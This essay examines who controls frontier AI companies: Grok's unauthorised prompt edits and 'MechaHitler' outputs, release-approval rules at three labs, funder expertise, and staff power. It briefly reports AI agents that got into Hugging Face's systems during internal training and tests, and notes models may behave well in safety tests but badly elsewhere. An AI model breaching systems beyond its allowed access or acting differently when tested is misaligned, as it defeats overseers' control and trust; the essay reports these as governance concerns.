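In February 2025, users noticed a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Grok briefly stopped using such sources. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the edit without asking anyone for confirmation, believing it would help. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

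Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved. No independent evidence confirms this, and the edit favoured Musk. But even if Babuschkin was right, an employee with access to the prompt could, without a colleague's approval, change what a widely used chatbot told people about its owner and the US president. The employee did not need shares, a board seat or much computing power to do this.

Babuschkin also argued that the system was working as it should, because anyone could read the prompt. Openness did help, but only after the edit had reached the public. Users could not have spotted a similar change to the training examples by reading the prompt, and might have taken its effects for an ordinary error. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". That is a weak explanation, since a company should not have to rely on every new employee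 understanding its culture to prevent unapproved changes.

The problem came back in May 2025, when Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed another unauthorised edit to the prompt and said this one had bypassed its review process. It promised to add further checks, monitor Grok around the clock and publish its prompts.

Software companies have ordinary safeguards against such edits. A second person reviews each change before it goes live, staff can reach only the systems they need for their work, records show who changed what, and engineers keep the previous version so they can restore it. OpenAI's framework requires several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure around its more dangerous models, and the changes must be recorded and reversible. Anthropic's 2024 plans included compulsory code review and temporary, limited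 access to model weights. These measures are most useful if companies also apply them to prompts and reward signals, since someone can change a model's behaviour without stealing or damaging its weights.

Review by a second person helps much less when the chief executive orders the edit, because a reviewer who reports to the chief executive may simply approve it. Anthropic recognises a version of this problem in its recommendations for the whole industry, where it suggests that companies whose models could automate AI research should be able to stop even the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff from getting around internal rules on how people use the models. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations regardless of what its competitors do.

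### Who can approve or stop a release?

Releasing a new model usually involves a more formal process than editing a prompt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish policies on severe risks, but under these policies the company itself ordinarily decides whether to release a model.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In-house experts, after comments from colleagues and usually some outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people; the board through its general powers |
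| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who test the model and prepare the safety case | Launch Review forum | The forum, by refusing approval; Google's management as the parent company |

Anthropic requires two people to make the decision, but this is a weaker check than it appears because co-founders have always held both posts. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained a little more power in April 2026. It can now demand an external review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and at least 200 employees receive the full report, which makes it harder for the two decision-makers to hide a serious disagreement among the experts.

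Anthropic has loosened its rules on when it must pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company's first safety policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the idea of meeting a fixed safety standard whatever its competitors did. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still commits to delay if it has a model that could automate AI research, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and lacks a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. In other cases it may pause but doesn't have to.

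The argument about competitors is reasonable, but accepting it leaves much more to the judgment of people who also have to pay the company's computing bills. The two people who make decisions under the policy also propose changes to it, although the board must approve those changes after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones, but the chief executive does not have to wait for its advice. On paper, the strictest rule in the April 2025 framework applies to models at the Critical level, which Astra reached in September 2026. OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. But OpenAI's leaders decide whether they are, subject to the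 board's oversight.

OpenAI has also begun to move its checks to earlier stages. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the revised framework OpenAI was preparing in August would include safeguards earlier in development and stronger ones when it scales up post-training. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still turning this proposal into a framework. The change makes sense because the agents that got into Hugging Face's systems did so during internal training and tests, before any release decision.

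Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. When a model becomes capable enough that it could cause severe harm, staff must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced the risk enough. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in February of that year that it would make such a model generally available only if the appropriate governance body approved this case. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) extended such reviews to large internal uses of models with advanced AI research abilities. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company can allow small, low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, without first completing the full assessment.

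Google also has an AGI Futures Council, which includes senior managers and Alphabet directors, but it advises on long-term risks and does not approve launches. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes some of the new technical standards but calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgment. The same criticism partly applies to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose outside reviewers can influence decisions but cannot make them.

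These procedures would probably not apply to the change in the minimum wage answer. Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms such as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from that framework and left it to the Model Spec, usage rules and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's separate framework for complying with the law includes election interference, but the company expects to address it mainly by monitoring models after release. A company could therefore change the political answers that millions of people receive without asking its safety group or board. The staff who maintain the prompt and the executives they answer to would make the decision.

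## Do funders need technical expertise to steer an AI company?

A funder can order a change to a chatbot's political answers without knowing how a system prompt works, and an engineer can make the change in an afternoon. Orders are less effective when a funder wants a company to do better research or hold back a dangerous model, because the funder depends on technical staff both to do the work and to report how it went. Technical knowledge would reduce that dependence, but it would also make it easier for the funder to interfere, and staff may respond badly to that.

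### The case for relying on others

A funder can steer an AI company without technical expertise, much as an airline's owner can choose routes, appoint a competent chief executive and pay independent inspectors to check the engines without knowing how to fly. The funder can ask for coding tools instead of a video generator, or refuse to pay for military work. These are questions about customers, money and values, and machine learning researchers have no special authority on them.

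A funder can also choose leaders who already want what it wants. The investor who saw Dario Amodei become frightened at a dinner in 2023 was judging his character, which did not require knowing how to train a model. For technical questions, a funder can hire advisers and outside testers who know more than it would after years of study.

Experts may also be biased towards their own profession. Pilny and Roesel's *Are Doctors Better Health Ministers?* compares German state health ministers between 1955 and 2017 who trained as physicians with those who did not. It says that experts can use their knowledge to carry out reforms but can also favour their colleagues. A funder who used to be an AI researcher might similarly be too willing to pay for work that other researchers admire.

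### The case for understanding the work

Suppose researchers ask for $2 billion to train a larger model and say that trials on small models predict a big improvement. A funder without technical knowledge can ask about the cost and schedule, but can't easily tell whether the trials were fair, whether a cheaper method would work as well, or whether the team left out failed trials. The funder would also struggle to judge a safety report, because a list of passed tests means little to someone who doesn't know which tests are missing. OpenAI's directors had full legal authority in 2023 but still struggled to find out what was happening in the company.

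Advisers help, but the funder has to choose them and decide whom to believe when they disagree. Many of the best-informed people work for AI companies, used to, or would like to.

A funder also cannot always set the goals first and leave the technical questions for later. OpenAI's founders decided they needed a very rich backer after their experiments showed how much large-scale computing helped. A donor who did not follow those experiments would have had trouble judging whether OpenAI needed billions of dollars or its leaders merely wanted them. Microsoft kept building its own AI expertise while it funded OpenAI, which suggests its chief executive did not think contracts and advisers were enough.

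### A model of the trade-off

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) introduced the distinction between formal and real authority in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. Their mathematical model describes a boss who can overrule a subordinate but may know less. Their examples include a board and its managers, and a thesis adviser and a student. The model can also describe a funder who can overrule technical staff.

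The funder and the staff must choose one of several projects that look identical until somebody investigates. At least one would be very bad for the funder and at least one very bad for the staff, so neither would choose blindly. The funder learns everything about the projects with probability *E* and otherwise learns nothing. The staff learn everything with probability *e* and otherwise learn nothing. Each side can raise its probability of learning by making more effort, but effort is burdensome.

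If the funder is informed, it picks its favourite project and earns *B*. If only the staff are informed, they propose their own favourite, which earns the funder *aB* on average, where *a* is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the staff's choice suits the funder. In a simple version, *a* is the chance that both sides prefer the same project, and the funder earns nothing if they don't. The uninformed funder approves the proposal because rejecting it or guessing would be worse. The staff then have real authority, although the funder has formal authority. If nobody is informed, no project goes ahead.

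Before the cost of learning, the funder's expected gain is therefore:

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eaB*

The first part comes from projects the funder chooses and the second from projects the staff choose. Raising *E* directly helps the funder, who gets its favourite project more often. But it also discourages the staff. They receive a private benefit *b*, such as an interesting job or a better reputation, when their favourite project goes ahead. The more often the funder overrules them, the less they gain from investigating.

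Staff add effort until the cost of an extra unit equals its benefit to them, (1 − *E*)*b*. If their total cost of effort is *be*²/2, an extra unit costs *be*. Setting this equal to the benefit gives *e* = 1 − *E*, so staff effort falls one for one as the funder becomes better informed.

The table shows this calculation with invented numbers, *B* = 100 and *a* = 0.7.

| Chance that the funder is informed (*E*) | Chance that staff are informed (*e*) | Gain from the funder's choices | Gain from the staff's choices | Total gain |
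|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 20 | 44.8 | 64.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 40 | 25.2 | 65.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 60 | 11.2 | 71.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 80 | 2.8 | 82.8 |

An ignorant funder gains 70, while one with a 20% chance of being informed gains only 64.8. Slight expertise is worse than none here because the funder overrules staff often enough to discourage them but rarely knows enough to replace their work. The funder gains more than 70 only when the chance of being informed exceeds about 57%. Even at 60%, the gain is just 71.2, so a learning cost above 1.2 would outweigh the benefit.

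A sensible funder might want to promise not to interfere, but once it knows which project it prefers, it has a strong reason to break the promise. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a boss who deals with the same staff repeatedly can build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. Being very busy also helps, because staff know the boss has no time to second-guess them. The boss can also give staff the formal right to make certain decisions.

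### When a little knowledge does no harm

The result depends heavily on how staff react. If the staff in the example were certain to be informed whatever the funder did, the gain at *E* = 0.2 would be 76 instead of 64.8, and more expertise would always help. Researchers at a frontier AI company have reasons to work hard besides getting their favourite project approved, including curiosity, competition with other laboratories and valuable shares. Aghion and Tirole's basic model assumes that staff don't respond to financial incentives, but they show that it can easily be extended to include profit sharing, which would make staff care more about profitable projects.

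The effect of expertise also depends on how closely the funder's and researchers' interests align. With these effort costs, slight expertise can hurt the funder only if *a* is above 0.5. At *a* = 0.9, when staff nearly always choose well for the funder, *E* has to reach about 0.89 before the funder is better off than with no expertise. A funder with good reason to trust its researchers should therefore mostly leave them alone, but even a little knowledge helps a funder whose interests differ sharply from theirs.

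That second funder may also find the knowledge hardest to get. Aghion and Tirole show that when interests differ enough, subordinates do better by withholding what they know, because a better-informed boss would overrule them more often.

In the model, a funder understands either everything or nothing, and an informed funder never makes a mistake and always overrules staff who want something else. Real funders can be half right, and those who are also confident could do more damage than the table indicates. But real funders can also use what they know to ask better questions and then let staff decide, which would discourage staff much less.

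The funder also needs formal authority to overrule anyone. Alphabet has that authority over Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk has it over xAI. Amazon does not have it over Anthropic, so its expertise would discourage Anthropic's researchers only if Amazon could interfere in some other way, perhaps through computing contracts. The formula also counts only the funder's gain, so a project that pays the funder 100 counts as 100 even if it endangers everyone else.

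Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with one of *monitoring*, in which both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes, and closer checking makes people behave better. Choosing the next training method resembles their original model, because staff have to look for the best answer and nobody knows it beforehand. Checking whether a company ran the safety tests it promised is much more like monitoring. A funder with some technical knowledge could therefore do more good by checking whether staff kept their promises than by choosing their experiments.

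Even a funder without technical expertise has some power if staff can produce evidence that others can verify. Aghion and Tirole point out that such a funder can refuse to approve any proposal until staff show that it would not be ruinous. A safety case works on the same principle. But someone on the funder's side must be able to check the evidence, or staff could satisfy the demand with a document that only looks convincing.

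### Do experts make better leaders?

Amanda Goodall, a management researcher, has studied whether organisations do better when their leaders have been good at the organisation's main work. For *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (Goodall, 2011), she took the 100 highest-scoring US hospitals in each of three fields (cancer, digestive disorders and heart disease) and checked whether each chief executive had trained as a doctor. The scores, out of 100, came from a 2009 ranking by the magazine US News and World Report.

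Hospitals run by physicians scored 8 to 9 points higher, about two-thirds of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the hospitals' scores varied. Cancer hospitals run by physicians averaged 31.6, compared with 23.6 for those run by other managers. The number of beds did not explain the gap. However, the chief executive's background accounted for only about 9% of the variation among cancer hospitals, and Goodall stresses that her results don't show that physicians are better leaders. The best hospitals may find it easier to recruit physicians as chief executives. Part of each score also came from a survey of physicians, who might rate a hospital more highly if a physician runs it.

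A later check of 370 German hospitals, using data for 2016, gave mixed results (Kaiser, Schmid and Schlüchtermann 2020, *Physician-leaders and hospital performance revisited*). It adjusted for hospital size, ownership, competition and the chief executive's time in the job. Hospitals run by physicians had fewer deaths from pneumonia and more satisfied patients. Those run by people with business or economics degrees had better results for hip and knee surgery and, on weaker evidence, better finances. Medical training seems to help with only some parts of running a hospital.

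Motor racing has clearer measures of success. *Expert Leaders in a Fast-Moving Environment* (Goodall and Pogrebna, 2014) covers 141 Formula One team leaders and 17,725 car entries from 1950 to 2011, and records how often a car finished in the top three.

| Team leader's earlier career | Cars finishing in the top three |
|---|---|
| Racing driver | 17% |
| Mechanic | 16% |
| Manager or entrepreneur from another industry | 12% |
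| Engineer with a degree | 8% |

Before any adjustments, cars were 6.6 percentage points more likely to finish in the top three if the team's leader was a former driver or mechanic. The result held when Goodall and Pogrebna allowed for the circuit, the year, the team and the number of cars. In *How to stay in pole position*, a popular article about the research, Goodall says a leader with ten years of competitive driving gave the team a 16% higher chance of doing well than a leader with no driving experience.

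Formula One depends on engineering, yet graduate engineers did worse than managers from other industries, which weakens the case that technical training is what matters. Goodall and Pogrebna explain that driving is the core of the business and that engineers were often less directly involved in racing. This is plausible, but before seeing the results one could just as easily have argued that designing cars was the core. Similarly, an AI company's core work might be research, engineering, or making a product that people will pay for, and each answer suggests a different kind of expert.

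The same paper reviews earlier work with similar results. Among 157 presidents of 55 research universities, a president's record of influential research helped predict how the university performed some years later. In US basketball between 1996 and 2003, the best former players tended to become more successful coaches. Surveys totalling 27,000 workers linked a boss's competence to employees' job satisfaction. In a British survey of 1,600 people, those whose supervisor could do their job if necessary were more satisfied. Job satisfaction may matter a lot to AI companies, because their researchers can easily find work elsewhere.

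These studies are about the people who run organisations, who are often not the people who fund them. In Formula One, Frank Williams owned and ran his own team, while Red Bull, a drinks company, hired Christian Horner to run one. If former drivers do make better team leaders, a drinks company can benefit by hiring one, even if it has no racing expertise itself. The research is therefore stronger evidence for putting experts in charge than for requiring funders to be experts. It also comes from fields with clear winners. A frontier AI company has no equivalent measure of whether its models are safe, so its funders will find it harder to tell whether they hired the right expert.

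### Do technically trained investors choose better?

The largest relevant study of investors is *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026). It covers 16,425 US venture investors with at least one known deal, and 68,010 companies they backed. A deal counted as a success if the company went public, reached a value of $1 billion, or sold for at least five times the money it had raised.

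Jackson and Strebulaev found that an investor's degree subject made no significant difference to individual deals, but it was associated with success over whole careers. People with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics made up 39.5% of all the investors studied but 52.3% of those with six or more successes. Some of that gap may exist because science degrees were more common among people who entered the industry earlier and have had longer to accumulate successes. But even among people who entered in the same year, business graduates had about 21% fewer successes, after adjustment for other differences in background.

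Practical experience mattered more than the subject of a degree. Investors who had founded or run a successful start-up went on to make about 35% more successful investments, while those whose start-up had failed made about 24% fewer. Running a company teaches people about customers and hiring as well as technology, so this result doesn't reflect technical skill alone. Founders with a good record may also get invitations to invest that others don't.

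*Evaluating Venture Technical Competence in Venture Capitalist Investment Decisions* tests technical judgment more directly, using data on 33 investors and 308 young companies that asked them for a first major round of funding. The more technically competent investors assessed companies' competence more accurately. But investors also gave higher ratings to companies whose technical strengths resembled their own. An investor who made a career in one kind of AI research may be good at spotting weak work but too generous to a team that shares the same assumptions.

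Both studies are about picking companies. Picking well is a large part of a funder's influence, but it is a different task from steering a company afterwards. Jackson and Strebulaev note that venture investors usually hold minority stakes with limited rights and take no part in daily operations. They could not separate skill at choosing good companies from skill at helping them. They excluded corporate venture capital firms, so their results offer little evidence about strategic investors such as Google and Amazon. An investment can also succeed financially even if the company's product harms other people.

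### Grok's political answers

Musk's control of xAI is a more direct test of what a person with almost unlimited authority can change. In 2025, New York Times reporters measured how the political slant of Grok's answers had shifted, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. They tested Grok with 41 questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. This recreated the chatbot's earlier behaviour, so differences between the answers should mostly reflect the prompts.

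By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had shifted the answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had shifted to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a summary on FlowingData, a website about data and statistics. Changing a prompt clearly had a large effect, but part of that effect was a leftward shift that nobody at xAI is known to have wanted.

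Some of Grok's answers changed soon after Musk complained about them. New England Public Media (2025) reports that Musk promised to "fix that by morning" after Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and that the answer changed to low fertility rates, which he often warns about. In June he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it called right-wing violence more deadly. When tested with a July prompt, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016.

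These examples suggest that Musk's wishes influenced the prompts, but they don't show that he ordered each change. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) wrote in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that it was unclear whether he was driving the changes.

The July changes also led to Grok's worst public failure. Around 6 July, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Within days, according to The Decoder, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", posting antisemitic comments and describing Hitler as a good leader. xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction. On 11 July it told Grok to be more independent and not to trust mainstream media blindly, and on 15 July it again allowed Grok to be politically incorrect.

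The new instruction probably contributed, since the failure followed so quickly, but it may not have been the only cause. xAI said that a later version of Grok, when asked for its surname, searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler", so the first incident had begun to affect what the chatbot said about itself. xAI restored the instruction a week later, so it evidently thought either that the instruction alone was not to blame or that the risk was worth taking.

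Someone who wants a chatbot to be less cautious about politics can write that instruction in one sentence. Predicting the instruction's other effects requires tests on a wide range of questions and people who know where a model is likely to go wrong. xAI had such people in July 2025, so having them is not enough if a company releases a change before they have tested it properly.

### How xAI lost its co-founders

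Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders, many of them accomplished researchers from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. By 28 March 2026, all eleven had reportedly left (The Next Web, *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company*, 2026). Christian Szegedy left in February 2025. Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, announced his departure on 10 February 2026, and Jimmy Ba, who co-wrote one of the most cited papers in AI, resigned within a day. The last two to leave were Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining, and Ross Nordeen, one of Musk's closest lieutenants.

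The researchers may have left because the owner didn't understand AI research well enough. Ba's departure gives this some support, because it reportedly followed tension over demands to improve the models' performance. The Next Web argues more generally that Musk's management style works well in hardware engineering but less well in research, where valuable people have many alternatives.

But several other things happened at the same time. SpaceX had bought xAI on 2 February in a deal that valued it at $250 billion, and people often leave after a takeover. Competitors were also offering researchers large pay packages, reportedly worth up to $300 million over four years at Meta. In mid-March Musk said that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that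 he had earlier told staff that some people suited the early stages of a company better than the later ones. By that account, some of the departures were part of his plan, although he had an obvious reason to describe them that way.

The eleven probably had different reasons, and few of them have explained themselves in public. In Aghion and Tirole's model, staff may try less hard when a boss overrules them, but these researchers could also leave. Within about a year, xAI lost people who had led its pretraining, reasoning work and engineering. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it also lost about a dozen senior engineers. Macrohard, a project to build an AI agent that could do any office worker's job, reportedly stopped when Toby Pohlen left a few weeks after taking charge of it.

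Lack of information does not seem to have been the main problem for at least one funder. In January 2026 Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI at a valuation of about $230 billion. Musk runs both companies, and few funders have had a chief executive who knew so much about the company receiving the money. Two months after the investment, he said that xAI needed rebuilding. Tesla shareholders are suing him, alleging that he directed their capital into his own venture. Their complaint is about a conflict of interest, which technical expertise would not have removed.

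xAI kept working after the departures. A number of core researchers stayed, among them Ronghang Hu and Long Zhao, according to 字母榜's *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026), a Chinese article about engineers who gained from SpaceX's public offering. In June an engineer from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, took over the team whose hundreds of subject experts help to train Grok, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported. The company then released Grok 4.6 in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), and Grok 4.7 in September, according to Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*.

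In August SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. On the day of the announcement, Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he was not used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) says this account came from five anonymous insiders. SpaceX has also laid off about 60 people, most of the team behind its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

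A rich enough owner can therefore replace lost expertise, but at a high price. Investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion in November 2025, and SpaceX paid about twice that nine months later. xAI seems to have lacked people who could turn computing power into competitive products. It probably had enough computing power, since SpaceX had enough chips to rent many of them to Anthropic.

Funding and technical knowledge are less separate at some other companies. The founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, funds it through his hedge fund, so he does not have to convince outside investors that a line of research is worthwhile. At Anthropic, the founders who control the general vote include the chief science officer and the head of interpretability research. The outside investors they rely on do not need to understand their experiments.

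The examples of DeepSeek and Anthropic do not prove that technical founders make better decisions. xAI also had technical founders, and the two companies differ from it in too many other ways for a fair comparison. Having an expert in charge also does not help outside funders check that expert's claims.

### Goals, answers and underlying behaviour

A funder does not need to understand how models learn to change an AI company's goals. At xAI, for example, Musk could move the company towards coding tools by buying Cursor, and away from video by closing most of a team. Technical knowledge becomes useful when a funder has to judge whether a goal is achievable, or whether a team that reports good progress is making any.

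A funder without expertise can also change a model's visible answers, provided that someone at the company will carry out the order. Anybody can read an answer about fertility rates and see whether it has changed. But a funder who checks only the answers it cares about will miss changes in the others, as the leftward shift in Grok's answers to social questions shows. It may also be checking only one product. The reporters found that the version of Grok sold to businesses, which ran without xAI's political instructions, gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The rightward slant evidently came mostly from the instructions rather than the model itself.

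A model's underlying behaviour is what it tends to do across many situations, including ones nobody has thought to test. One example is Grok 4's tendency to search for Musk's opinions. xAI quickly changed the prompt, which could have hidden the tendency without removing it from the model, and a funder reading the new answers could not have told which had happened. A funder also could not tell from a model's good behaviour in safety tests that it behaved badly elsewhere.

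A funder most needs expertise to control a system's underlying behaviour, but it could employ a few researchers who can read raw test results, run their own tests and report directly to the funder instead of to the company's chief executive. They would do least harm to the staff's initiative if they checked whether the company had kept its safety promises and left the choice of experiments to the staff. They would need access to the company's models and records. A funder with no votes can't compel the company to grant that access later, so it should ask for it before handing over the money.

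## How much power do researchers and engineers have?

Most technical staff have no formal say in choosing directors or approving releases. But a company can't train a frontier model if the people who know how to do it leave, and it may lose customers or political support if they publicly object to its plans. A funder that wants its own researchers to check an AI company must recruit them from the same small group of people that AI companies compete to hire.

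### Where the power comes from

Companies pay a few researchers enormous sums because one good idea can be worth more than the researcher's pay. Anthropic's bills for the coming year are about $70 billion, mostly for computing, so a method that achieved the same results with 1% less computing would free roughly $700 million worth of capacity. That is more than double the largest offers Meta reportedly made to researchers, which were $300 million over four years.

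Less famous staff are also paid well. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Companies also try to buy whole teams. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered paying over $5 billion for Goodfire, a start-up that studies what happens inside models. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could do more good by staying independent.

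Some of what makes these people valuable exists only in their heads. A company owns its code and records, but a researcher may remember things competitors would like to know, such as which promising ideas failed or why an odd setting stops a training run from crashing. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

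Employees who move to a competitor may not take documents or reveal trade secrets, but they keep their experience. California courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, which helps staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. By contrast, Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some departing staff in Britain to stay out of the industry for up to a year.

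Staff have much more power if they leave together, because a team can carry on its work elsewhere. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a company that investors valued at $1.5 trillion within six years. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft en masse, which was enough to bring back Sam Altman. However, a team that wants to build frontier models needs a lot of computing power, so if it leaves one funder, it usually has to find another.

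Technical staff can also influence people outside the company, who assume that insiders are well informed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned on social media that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Outside critics had made similar arguments for years but received far less attention.

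### What limits it

Pay in shares gives staff a reason to keep quiet. An employee with $5 million of shares loses $500,000 if a public warning lowers the price by 10%. Leaving can cost even more, because companies usually hand over shares in stages and a person who resigns forfeits the rest. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested (become his to keep). A public listing weakens this incentive somewhat, since staff can sell the shares they already own and then no longer need to worry about the price.

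Companies can also restrict what people say after they leave. In May 2024, Vox published documents in which OpenAI threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless, within 60 days, they signed a release that barred them from criticising the company. OpenAI had included the threat in its paperwork since 2019, which discouraged some of the best-informed potential critics from speaking out. Altman apologised and promised to stop using it. Ordinary confidentiality agreements still apply at all the main companies.

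Dismissal is a more direct threat. OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team around the start of October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's independent inquiry, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

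OpenAI said that all three had repeatedly broken its rules on handling information, and it did not connect the dismissals to METR or the incident. Korbak said the company told him, but never in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI accused her of getting into an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

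OpenAI has not published its specific reasons for dismissing the three, so outsiders can't tell who is right. They may have broken sensible rules, but the dismissals can frighten their former colleagues either way. In January, OpenAI promised in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) to protect anyone who raised concerns in good faith from retaliation. Staff have less reason to trust that promise if they can't find out whether a colleague was dismissed for misconduct or for being inconvenient. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three wrote that current employees were "afraid to speak".

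Finally, a company can often find somebody else to do the work. xAI kept releasing models after all eleven of Musk's co-founders had reportedly left. A researcher who refuses a task on principle may know that a colleague or competitor will accept it, which makes refusing seem like a personal sacrifice that achieves nothing.

### Three open letters

Staff can reduce the risk to each individual by acting together. Three letters, one from 2018 and two from 2026, had very different results.

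| Letter | Demand | Signatories | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, April 2018 | Google should leave a military AI project and never build technology for war | About 4,000 Google staff | Google defended the project, then decided in June not to renew the contract | Google promised not to build AI weapons, but dropped the promise in 2025 |
| Defense Department dispute, February 2026 | Google and OpenAI should join Anthropic in refusing mass surveillance of Americans and killing without human oversight | About 900 Google and OpenAI staff | OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department almost at once | OpenAI later tightened the wording on surveillance; Google reportedly signed an agreement too |
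| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government should support an international effort to make a deliberate slowdown possible | 1,171 staff of several companies | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it | Voluntary safety commitments, but no agreed limit on speed |

About a dozen Google employees resigned over Project Maven, which used AI to analyse video from military drones. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers also refused to build a security feature that would have helped Google win other sensitive military contracts, and the company postponed the feature. Google could give up the Maven contract fairly cheaply. It told staff the contract was worth about $9 million, although leaked emails suggested executives hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. Other contractors continued the project, so the protesters had much more influence over Google than over the military.

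The signatories of the February 2026 letter failed to stop the Defense Department from playing AI companies off against one another. OpenAI announced its agreement on 27 February, the same day that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Altman said the agreement contained the same two prohibitions, but OpenAI had accepted the use of its models for all lawful purposes, and critics thought the wording left gaps. He soon conceded that OpenAI had rushed, and the company added clearer limits on surveillance. Staff may have contributed to that change, but customers were also complaining loudly. The Information reported in April that Google had signed a classified agreement covering any lawful purpose.

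The size of the protests partly explains the different results. The 4,000 signatories in 2018 were nearly 5% of the workforce of Google's parent company, while the roughly 800 Google signatories in 2026 were less than 0.5%. Refusal had also become much riskier for Google by 2026, since the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing that same week. Neither group of signatories threatened to resign together, whereas 97% of OpenAI's staff made that threat in 2023.

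### What followed *Pacing the Frontier*

The July letter was unusual because many of the signatories ran the companies. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and four of Anthropic's founders: chief executive Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Christopher Olah. The founders hold a majority of the votes at Anthropic, and those four are enough to direct how it is used. Because bosses signed alongside their staff, the letter was mostly an appeal to the government rather than to management.

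*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Its signatories thought competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone, so they asked the US government to help develop the technical and political means of slowing everyone down together. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, points out that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Signing something that one's employer had endorsed took little courage, so the number of names is weaker evidence of strong feeling than it was at Google in 2018.

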